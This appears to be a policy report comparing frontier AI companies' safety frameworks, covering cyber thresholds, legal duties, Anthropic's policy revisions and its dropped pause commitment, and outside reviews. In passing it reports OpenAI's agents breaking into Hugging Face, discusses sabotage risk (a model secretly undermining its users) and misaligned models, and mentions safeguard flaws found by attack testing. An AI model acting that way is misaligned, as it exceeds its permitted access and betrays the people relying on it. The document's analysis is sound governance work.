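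| Google DeepMind, Level 1 | gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | How much harm would follow |
| Anthropic | No threshold in its voluntary policy since February 2026 | – |

OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's single level describe roughly the same danger, and Anterola and colleagues think the two companies could agree on a common minimum. But one level depends on ability and the other on consequences, so a model could reach one without reaching the other.

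Anterola and colleagues calculate expected yearly harm as the number of attempted attacks, times the share that succeed, times the damage from each success. To use invented numbers, if there are 1,000 attempts a year without AI, 5% succeed, and each success does $2 million of damage, the yearly harm is $100 million. Suppose also that Google DeepMind regarded an extra $1 billion of harm a year as severe.

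Model A can run a whole attack by itself, but it is slow and expensive, so few criminals bother. Attempts rise to 1,500 and the success rate to 8%, resulting in 120 successful attacks and $240 million of harm. The model fits OpenAI's description of High, but it adds only $140 million of harm, so it doesn't cross Google DeepMind's threshold.

Model B can't run an attack, but it can patiently and cheaply coach people who want to learn how. Attempts rise to 8,000 and the success rate to 10%, which makes 800 successes and $1.6 billion of harm. That is $1.5 billion more than before, so the model crosses Google DeepMind's threshold. It might not reach OpenAI's High level, because both examples in that definition involve automation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the policy, warns about this kind of model, which greatly strengthens human attackers before it automates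 anything.

Crossing a threshold also has different consequences at each company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the Critical threshold needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. Under the April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's framework, a model with dangerous cyber abilities needs safeguards on its use only for external release, though security for its weights matters before then. That version added a lower warning level for weapons of mass destruction and for AI research and misalignment, but not for cyberattacks.

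This difference now matters in practice. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Tarre (2026) notes in *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* that OpenAI had classed its earlier systems as High. Neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic has a level equivalent to Critical, so the same test results would have triggered a different procedure at either company.

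Anthropic sets out tiers for cyberattacks in a separate document for complying with Californian law, but not in its voluntary policy. An earlier version of the policy described dangerous cyber abilities but added that the exact threshold and safeguards were "not clear at present", and the February 2026 version dropped the category. The thresholds Anthropic listed in July 2026 concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. A reader who compared only the voluntary policies would wrongly conclude that Anthropic has no system for judging the risk of cyberattacks.

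The industry's own account is more optimistic. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes an "emerging industry consensus" on two dangers: models that help non-experts carry out sophisticated attacks, and models that attack without human involvement. The companies do mostly worry about these two dangers, but the Forum concedes that they haven't agreed on what counts as "significant" help, and Amazon's threshold concerns a moderately skilled attacker instead of a beginner. The Forum's table of thresholds also includes Anthropic's description of cyber abilities but omits Anthropic's admission that it hadn't settled on a threshold. Anthropic dropped the cyber category eleven days after the Forum published the paper.

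Anterola and colleagues propose replacing the frameworks' different wordings with a shared test that simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. No model from before 2026 completed it, but GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six of ten. The shared minimum threshold would be any completion rate reliably above zero, and companies could still set stricter ones.

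Every company would have to run the test under the same conditions. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 3% and 56%, so a few more or fewer attempts could change the verdict. Models also get further with more computing power, so a company that used little in its tests could honestly report zero successes. Anterola and colleagues could not produce a similar threshold for biological weapons because too little evidence connects test scores with harm.

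### Why the frameworks came to look alike

Governments, shared advisers and imitation of Anthropic could each have produced the frameworks' common structure. These influences came at different times, so the dates help to distinguish their effects.

The pledge that companies made in Seoul in May 2024 best explains when most of the frameworks appeared. Its deadline was the Paris summit of 10–11 February 2025, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025). *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled during 2025, to at least twelve. METR had already counted twelve in March, so about seven must have appeared within roughly three months, which is unlikely to have happened without a deadline. Google DeepMind (2025), which already had a framework, issued its second version on 4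 February.

The pledge explains less about what the frameworks contain. It called for thresholds, but three of the twelve frameworks don't have them. Some signatories published no framework. Seventeen Chinese developers made similar promises around the end of 2024, according to Pistillo, but METR's list a year later included no Chinese company.

The pledge shouldn't get credit for every framework that followed it, because companies chose whether to sign, and those already inclined to write a safety policy were probably the readiest to promise one. But inclination alone doesn't explain why so many companies wrote one in the same winter.

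Shared templates better explain the similar contents. METR published its catalogue in August 2024, six months before the February deadline, so policy teams writing a framework could have used its nine elements as a checklist. If some did, METR's comparison helped cause the resemblance.

The evidence for this is suggestive. The Frontier Model Forum's report on cyber risks links to the catalogue, and Google DeepMind's framework also cites METR. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy new laws, credits METR's original proposal and "industry best practices", but doesn't name Anthropic. The Forum has published its own description of what a framework should contain, and all its members now have frameworks.

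A company that followed METR's catalogue was also copying the three frameworks that the catalogue summarised, and Anthropic had written its own framework with METR's advice. The headings alone therefore don't show who influenced whom.

Wording might show where a framework's provisions came from, since two teams can independently decide to have thresholds but are unlikely to write the same sentence. METR and SaferAI counted and scored provisions but did not measure how much text the documents share. Plagiarism-detection software could compare each late framework with Anthropic's policy, METR's drafts and the Seoul text, and show which it overlaps with most.

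In the passages that METR and SaferAI quote, G42 promises to seek outside advice on "capability and safeguards assessments", nearly the same phrase that Anthropic used, and both companies let staff report breaches anonymously. G42 seems to have borrowed from Anthropic, perhaps through its own advisers. Microsoft grades risks as low, medium, high or critical, as OpenAI did in its first framework, but cybersecurity teams have long used the same four words, so Microsoft may not have taken them from OpenAI.

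Anthropic's more distinctive arrangements have spread much less. SaferAI found no other company with a clear equivalent of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board that receives the company's safety reports. So if companies imitated Anthropic, they mostly copied the general structure of its framework. Google DeepMind has continued to read Anthropic's documents. Its April 2026 framework lists Anthropic's compliance framework for California, then four months old, among its sources.

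### What the law has added

Legal duties came too late to explain the first twelve frameworks, except where companies anticipated them. A draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already called for such a document in January 2025. But Williams and Freund describe the companies' frameworks as a foundation for California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, so where a framework matches the law, lawmakers may have copied the company.

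SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how they set thresholds. A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The European code is one way to show compliance with the AI Act. Companies that sign it must give regulators a framework with measurable levels of risk, at least one of which their models have not yet reached. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both define a catastrophe as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.

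Legal pressure shows most clearly in the documents that companies wrote for these laws. OpenAI's voluntary framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Its legal framework adds nuclear and radiological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and adopts the figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion. Anthropic's legal framework covers cyberattacks, which its voluntary policy later dropped. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major developer to publish such a plan, on 19 December, less than two weeks before California's law took effect.

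Some of the additions contain little detail. OpenAI gives three detailed tiers for cyberattacks, taking most of the wording of the upper two from its voluntary framework. It gives no tiers for harmful manipulation and calls its approach to that risk "exploratory". A table that recorded only which risks each company covers would show the two entries as equal.

Companies can now also keep two separately evolving documents, one for legal requirements and one for voluntary commitments. Anthropic handles legal requirements outside its voluntary policy and declines to use any statute's definition of catastrophe in that policy. The legal documents will probably grow more alike, since they cover the same questions, while the voluntary ones can diverge. Anyone comparing companies will have to decide which document to score. SaferAI chose Anthropic's voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive,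 but did so before Anthropic removed the policy's cyber category.

Companies are also trying to shape future rules. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a law that would require developers to test for four kinds of risk, including offensive cyber operations (Anthropic, 2026). This is consistent with its argument that some safeguards only make sense if every developer adopts them, but Anthropic is also asking the government to require something that its own voluntary policy had stopped tying to a threshold.

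None of these laws yet sets a common level of safety. Anterola and colleagues point out that SB 53 penalizes a developer for failing to follow its own framework, but not for setting a threshold too high. A company with strict, specific promises therefore has more ways to break the law than one that promises to act "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments can expose a company to liability, and regard this exposure as part of a framework's purpose. A company's lawyers may disagree and make the commitments in the next version less specific.

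## How companies revised their commitments with rivals in view

Anthropic has revised its framework eight times since 2023, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have rewritten theirs too. By the summer of 2026, four of the five had weakened their most demanding promise, the promise to stop, and some had added references to their rivals. If comparison only pushed standards up, the companies would have kept their stronger promises through these revisions.

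### The escape clause in Anthropic's footnote

Anthropic's first framework allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in response to another developer, but only in an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund quote an example from a footnote, a "clearly bad actor" scaling up its AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was probably imminent. AI also had to be useful for stopping that actor.

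In the second version, of October 2024, Anthropic widened the clause so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. For example, if a rival was about to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, and had built no filters for it, Anthropic might have weakened its own filters, which the 2023 wording would have required it to keep. However, Anthropic also promised to invest heavily in persuading the American government to act on the risk.

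Escape clauses were already a familiar part of such commitments by then. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the work on the third version of Anthropic's policy, had recommended them, and METR had drafted wording for them. They were proposed because careless developers might ignore the commitments, leaving only the careful ones to slow down.

But few readers would have learned from the policy's opening page that the clause made the promise to pause depend on rivals. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) began by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards, which made the promise look unconditional.

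### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped the pause commitment and changed how its safeguards depend on competitors. As Williams and Freund explain, it used to start from strict future safeguards, which it could justify relaxing if competitors did less. It now starts from more modest safeguards, which it promises to keep whatever competitors do, and will add stronger ones if competitors adopt them or if it has a clear lead.

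The modest set of measures includes the ASL-3 protections Anthropic already had, so the company did not weaken any safeguard then in use. The stronger measures became "industry-wide recommendations", which Anthropic will argue for but won't promise to follow alone. One of these recommendations is security good enough to stop government hackers from stealing a model's weights, which the research organisation RAND calls Security Level 4.

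Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains the company's revised commitment as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. It therefore weakened its promise because of what rivals might do, not because a particular rival had retreated.

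In return, Anthropic added two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals that Anthropic calls public targets, not hard commitments. In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, Anthropic explains how dangerous it thinks its models are, what protects against those dangers, and why it believes the benefits justify the remaining risk.

| Version | Effective | Selected changes |
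|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First version, with the emergency footnote |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Wider escape clause; full tests every six months instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | No more promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No pause commitment; new commitments about competitors, Roadmaps and Risk Reports |
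| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside review and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapon |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revised threshold for automated research; at least 200 employees see the full Risk Report, instead of all staff with regular clearance |

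The later versions strengthened the commitments in some ways and weakened them in others. Version 3.2 gave an overseer more power, while version 3.4 reduced the number of employees who see everything.

### A threshold that moved as models approached it

Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research several times, and the timing is awkward for the company. Under the second version, a model would cross the lower of two thresholds if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher. Anthropic would then have had to explain in an "affirmative case" how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but wrote that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult".

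Two weeks later, in version 3.0, Anthropic replaced both thresholds with one close to the old upper one. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the pace of progress. The second test is very demanding. If a normal year's gains in computing power and methods were equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at double the pace would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase.

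In July 2026 Anthropic added that a steady pace of progress would not meet the threshold, even if AI tools were the only thing keeping it steady. This would apply, for example, if a chip shortage would otherwise have halved the rate of progress and AI made up the difference. Anthropic argues that the threshold should capture AI progress that speeds up further AI progress, and that a steady trend gives little reason to expect this.

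Anthropic calls a model past the threshold "highly capable". Its policy requires outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers such a model. For other Risk Reports, it requires a review only if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. Two of the policy's three commitments about competitors also apply only to highly capable models.

Still, Anthropic did some of what the old threshold would have required. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write sabotage risk reports for all frontier models clearly more capable than that one, whether or not they crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6. It also started piloting outside review before its policy required any. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but found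 it plausible that they had already crossed their early-warning threshold.

### How the competitor commitments pull against each other

Since Version 3.0 (2026), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has included an appendix that sets out what the company will do in three situations. The last row of the table describes the situation that none of the three covers.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay if necessary? |
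|---|---|---|
| It clearly leads in highly capable models | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while the lead lasts |
| All competitors at or near that level have strong safety measures | To match or exceed their overall safety | Yes |
| One competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |
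| It has no clear lead, and at least one competitor at or near that level is lax | Nothing extra | It makes no promise |

The matching commitment in the third row raises standards towards those of the best competitor. The commitment in the fourth row lowers them, because a single lax competitor releases Anthropic from its promise to delay. Standards in the small model also rose when companies were measured against the best performer and fell when they were measured against the worst.

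Whether rivals lead Anthropic to strengthen or weaken a safeguard depends on what the safeguard costs. If a rival has shown that a filter is cheap, Anthropic's commitment to match its rivals covers it. Pausing for six months or defending against government hackers costs too much for that commitment to apply, so whether Anthropic does either depends more on the laxest serious competitor. Companies could therefore all adopt stronger filters while giving up on pausing.

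The second situation will also be rare. Suppose Anthropic has five competitors at the relevant level, and each independently has an 80% chance of having strong safety measures. The chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Even if all five did, Anthropic would need strong evidence of it, which would be hard to get about a secretive company.

Anthropic says it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, so outside comparisons could help it decide what its own policy requires. A credible report that every rival had good safeguards could trigger its duty to match them, while a report that one rival had poor safeguards could have the opposite effect. METR and others who compare companies could therefore influence Anthropic even if nobody cared about their grades.

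When no promise to delay applies, Anthropic can justify going ahead by arguing that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models, which is called marginal risk. If the industry's overall risk is high and this argument is part of its reasoning, Anthropic requires itself to publish how its safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, its board and the Trust must both approve the report. The company also promises to admit when a model is dangerous in absolute terms, and says it would strongly consider pausing in situations the appendix doesn't cover.

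These conditions make a marginal-risk clause harder to use quietly. They govern how its use is explained and approved, but they don't set a level of risk at which Anthropic must stop.

### Rivals in other companies' frameworks

OpenAI added a similar provision ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. Fortune (2025) reported in April that OpenAI, which had previously refused to release any model above "medium" risk, would now release "high" risk models with suitable safeguards. OpenAI would also consider releasing a "critical" risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The move from medium to high is smaller than it looks because the old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, while the new levels describe what a model can do without them.

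OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the level of risk in the world has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

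That last condition requires OpenAI to stay more protective than its rival, but still lets it weaken its safeguards a lot. For example, if the rival's safeguards scored 2 on an invented scale and OpenAI's scored 7, OpenAI could drop to 3 and still meet the condition. If several companies had such clauses, the others could lower their safeguards to just above those of the company with the weakest.

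Google DeepMind adopted marginal-risk language in September 2025. Anthropic had tried to prevent this kind of reasoning in 2023 by excluding other companies' models from its baseline.

In its first framework, Meta judged a model's danger by whether it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. A model would not meet that test, however dangerous it was, if an attacker could get the same help from a rival's model. The test had a reasonable purpose, since withholding information that anyone can find elsewhere protects nobody. But it did not account for the further harm a second dangerous model could do, for instance by being cheaper, easier to modify or available in more countries.

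xAI's change from "would" to "may" is different because it doesn't mention rivals. It simply gives the company more discretion. A weaker text can therefore have nothing to do with competition, and xAI's revision alone shouldn't count as evidence of joint weakening.

The order of these changes limits who could have influenced whom. Anthropic widened its clause in October 2024, OpenAI followed in April 2025 and Google DeepMind in September, and Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have taken the idea of an escape clause from Anthropic or from METR, but they can't have been reacting to version 3.0, which came later.

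### Anthropic's account of the race to the top

Anthropic still believes in a race to the top. In its post on version 3.0 of its framework, the company describes what it hoped the framework would do and how far each hope came true.

Anthropic claims to have influenced other companies' frameworks and later laws. It also wanted to put pressure on itself by making safeguards a requirement for launching a model, and says this worked. To meet its own ASL-3 standard, it had to develop increasingly accurate filters. This success depended on a deadline, which the pause commitment also provided, and had nothing to do with rivals.

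Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would be a clear signal that could persuade governments and competitors to act. Instead, its models entered what the company calls a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

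Governments also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and the hardest safeguards turned out to be more than any single company could put in place. RAND describes its top security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

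Karnofsky defends the new version by arguing that outsiders will compare companies' risk reports and roadmaps, where they used to compare promises. This argument is somewhat appealing because a promise about a future model requires little of a company until the model exists, whereas a company that reports every few months has to describe safeguards already in place. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the policy changes since the previous report and breaks its argument about misaligned models into eight numbered claims, so critics can dispute them one at a time.

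Roadmap goals are also easier to check than a pledge to pause. In February, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people who find them. It gave itself until January 2027 and had only moderate confidence of succeeding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it finished in October. It had met some earlier goals, which were presumably easier, by launching research projects and completing an internal report.

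Like Weitzman's factory, a company judged on whether it meets the goals in its roadmap has a reason to set modest ones. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Comparison would help most if outsiders looked at how ambitious each company's goals were as well as how many it met.

### What the critics objected to

The harshest criticism came from AI safety researchers who had taken the pause commitment literally. Some said that Anthropic's staff had repeatedly described the policy to them as binding, and that people had chosen jobs on that basis. They had expected Anthropic to revise the policy's tests and safeguards, but not to drop the promise to pause. Others argued that the promise had never been a commitment, since Anthropic could rewrite it at will. On this view, Anthropic would only ever have paused if its leaders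 thought it was a good idea.

Karnofsky replied that he had always expected large changes to such a new kind of policy, and that he had argued for conditional commitments mainly because he thought they would lead to regulation. He also said he had seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom. Both sides can be partly right, since the footnote did make the promise conditional but Anthropic let many people believe otherwise. Williams and Freund also criticise Anthropic for this.

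Critics also disputed Anthropic's account of the political climate. They argued that a leading developer helps create that climate, and that a company forced by competition to drop a safety promise should be asking loudly for help. Later, in November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing and a slower pace of development, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But he also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and said Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that it couldn't build AI safely.

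Williams and Freund were fairly negative at first but became more positive, mainly because of the new reports. They still worried about the loss of the pause commitment, since publishing a report that calls the risk unacceptable would attract less attention than stopping. They also thought Anthropic could have made more commitments that didn't depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability.

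In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, some by adding conditions about competitors. The reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. That is more a reason to question how severely they judged the changes than whether the changes happened, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new texts.

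### What rivals have done since

Williams and Freund hoped that other companies would copy Anthropic's Risk Reports and Roadmaps, but feared that they would use its retreat as an excuse to do the same. Nine months later, the evidence for both is mixed.

Outside review has spread the most. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR was getting access similar to an employee's and would publish its findings. A month later, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce to examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

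Imitation isn't the only explanation for this apparent race to the top. Anthropic had signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and METR had run its pilot assessment at four companies early in the year. OpenAI also had its own reason to want outside scrutiny, because its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

It is less clear that risk reports have spread. In March, Williams and Freund wrote that no other frontier company gave a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed. OpenAI has since moved in that direction. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The paper says these documents should become safety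 cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, but calls that an aspiration. New laws also require some reporting on catastrophic risk, so companies may produce similar documents without copying Anthropic. There is little sign so far that rivals have adopted public roadmaps.

It is harder to tell whether Anthropic's change gave rivals an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Google DeepMind and Meta both updated their frameworks in 2026, and the Future of Life Institute credits both with covering more. Google DeepMind added manipulation, misalignment and the company's own use of its models, while Meta gave more detail on how it identifies threats. The Institute also told Google DeepMind to reverse its backsliding on pause commitments, but did not say how much of that backsliding came after Anthropic's change. The updates fit a pattern in which frameworks get longer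 and more detailed while promises to pause get weaker.

OpenAI is the clearest case of a company planning stricter safety rules, and the reasons it gives concern its own models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the rewrite also came after Astra neared the critical threshold for cyberattacks, and that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing needs. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI considers a framework written largely in December 2023 obsolete for models that can hack on their own. It was still working on a replacement in late September and had apparently not published one by early December. It will be worth checking whether the new version keeps the provision on competitors' releases.

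### Learning, candour or joint weakening

A company might weaken its written commitments because it learned that a measure didn't work, because it admits it would not have kept a promise, or because its rivals do less. Only the last is joint weakening, but a framework's score looks the same in all three cases.

When a company revises a commitment because of what it has learned, there should be evidence about how well the commitment worked. Anthropic's move from testing every three months to every six is a fair example. In 2024, the company disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and explained that the three-month schedule had made teams put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. That explanation doesn't depend on what rivals were doing. But the change also relaxed a rule that Anthropic had just broken, so a sceptic could reasonably ask whether the six-monthly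 tests were more thorough or the company had learned only that the old rule was inconvenient.

Anthropic's changes to its research threshold are harder to judge. Anthropic says the reasons have to do with definition, and the concept is hard to define. An outsider could test this explanation by applying the old and new definitions to the same models. If the new definition made it clearer both when a model had crossed the threshold and when it had not, that would support the view that Anthropic changed it because of what it had learned. If the new definition gave a different answer only when the old one was about to trigger an obligation, that would support the reviewers' complaint.

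Openly dropping a promise changes a company's written policy without changing its plans. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and concluded that it was better to drop the promise openly than to keep it and use the escape clause when the time came. They also say the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause or very costly safeguards.

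If the candour reading is right, Anthropic should find it easier, with the pause gone, to admit that its models are dangerous or have crossed a line. METR judged that the July models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold, which suggests that there is still disagreement about this. But this is only one case, and the threshold has proved hard to define. A better test would be to count, across several Risk Reports, how often outside reviewers thought the company had understated a risk.

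If a company weakens its commitments because of rivals, its plans should change along with its written policy. It would cancel a security project or shorten its testing after a competitor did the same, and it should restore the measure if competitors became stricter. Anthropic gives competition as its reason, which is direct evidence of joint weakening, at least in anticipation of what rivals might do. But it kept its existing protections and weakened only a promise about the future.

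The companies' latest proposals give some support to this reading. Amodei wants the law to block any developer from training or deploying a model past certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This is close to Anthropic's 2023 promise, but it would bind every developer. On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared standards under which developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) explains that OpenAI wants shared standards so that cautious companies don't lose out to faster ones.

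If both companies mean this, competition keeps their own promises weak. But until someone enacts a rule that binds everyone, a company gives up little by asking for one. Faisal notes that OpenAI named no first threshold, timetable or means of enforcement, and didn't mention government. In July, the Future of Life Institute had made a similar complaint about the companies' earlier statements in favour of a possible pause, which would take effect only if several companies in several countries stopped at once.

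Internal records would distinguish the three readings better than any public text. Drafts and minutes could show whether a company had budgeted for the safeguards it later dropped, whether it had planned for a pause, and whether staff discussed a rival's framework before changing their own. METR now has people inside both Anthropic and OpenAI to assess risk. They could also ask why a commitment changed, if the companies let them publish the answer.

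## Whether conduct follows the published text

A company can weaken its framework without weakening any safeguard, as Anthropic did in February 2026, or improve the document without changing anything else. Outsiders learn what companies actually do mostly from the companies' own disclosures, the few reviewers they let in, and accidents.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023 fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple made the same ones in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether the companies had kept them. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company limits access to model weights to staff who need it, and looked for evidence in what each company had itself published by the end of 2024. Two people scored every question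 separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). The other ten companies scored between 13% (Apple) and 53% (IBM).

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and tracing AI-made content | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
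| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% |
| Testing models by attacking them (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Using AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

Watermarking scored so high partly because companies that make no images or sound passed by default. But the eight that do make them still averaged 84%, higher than the average for any other commitment. Many of them follow a common technical standard, and six of the eight sit on the steering committee of the coalition behind it. Outsiders can also check the product for a watermark.

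Nobody outside a company can check how it guards its model weights, and a company that describes its defences in detail may help a thief. Some of the signatories barely develop models, so they have little to guard. These are fair reasons for saying little, but at least one company earned each of the three points for weight security, so others could probably have said more. The paper gives two averages because it scores Palantir at zero in one place and 100% in another.

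The study measures whether a company has shown that it kept a promise. A company that protects its model weights without disclosing it gets a zero, and a company can earn a point while doing something that works against the promise. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers rejected some companies' claims. Salesforce, for instance, credited itself with rewarding people who report flaws, but never specified that its reward programme covered its AI systems.

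There is also no record of what the companies would have done without the commitments. All 16 reported what their models can do, but they might have done so anyway because it is good advertising. None earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology and its limitations.

Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. The gap resembles the one between early and late adopters in the civil service study, but the kind of company seems to matter more than when it signed. Six of the seven July signatories were large developers that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum when the researchers scored them. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September average.

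### A safeguard that did spread

Filters against biological weapons are the best example of a costly practice that several companies now use. Anthropic switched its filters on as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025.

The dates don't quite fit the idea that rivals then copied Anthropic. OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini already described a separate monitor that blocked risky questions about biology and chemistry. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as having "High" biological capability under its own framework, also as a precaution, and applied stronger safeguards. In August, xAI described filters on questions to Grok 4 about biological and chemical weapons, and Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had triggered its early warning for such weapons.

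The companies' own tests best explain this timing. Several developers' models reached a worrying level of biological knowledge within a few months of each other, and the developers' frameworks required them to respond. Anthropic's example may still have helped, because the research it published on its filters in early 2025 gave other companies a tested design and an idea of the cost.

Regulation came too late to explain the first filters. The European Union's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and California's law took effect in January 2026. Both could have influenced xAI and may help keep the filters in place. OpenAI has since supported a California bill, AB 1864, on safeguards against AI-enabled biological threats.

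American and British government institutes have also worked with OpenAI to attack its safeguards against biological misuse, according to brainai-pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of an OpenAI announcement. In separate security work, the American institute found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that allowed an attack to succeed about half the time, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Companies respond much faster to outsiders who break a safeguard and explain how they did it than to outsiders who grade a document.

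Not every developer can adopt the practice in this form. The filters run alongside a model on the developer's servers, so a company that gives away its model's weights can't make users keep the filters. Such a company would have to change its business to adopt Anthropic's safeguard.

### Reviewers who saw behind the text

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments that its models pose little risk, with access that the public doesn't have. For its review of a pilot report on the risk of sabotage, in which a model secretly undermines the people using it, METR (2025) read the unredacted report and interviewed key employees. It also read an unredacted draft critique by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, so it could see where people inside the company disagreed with the company's argument.

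The next spring, METR (2026) reviewed the February version of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 and then a revised draft. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR's evidence included five passages that the public could not read and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved some parts. In May, METR (2026) published a similar pair of reviews of Anthropic's argument about automated research.

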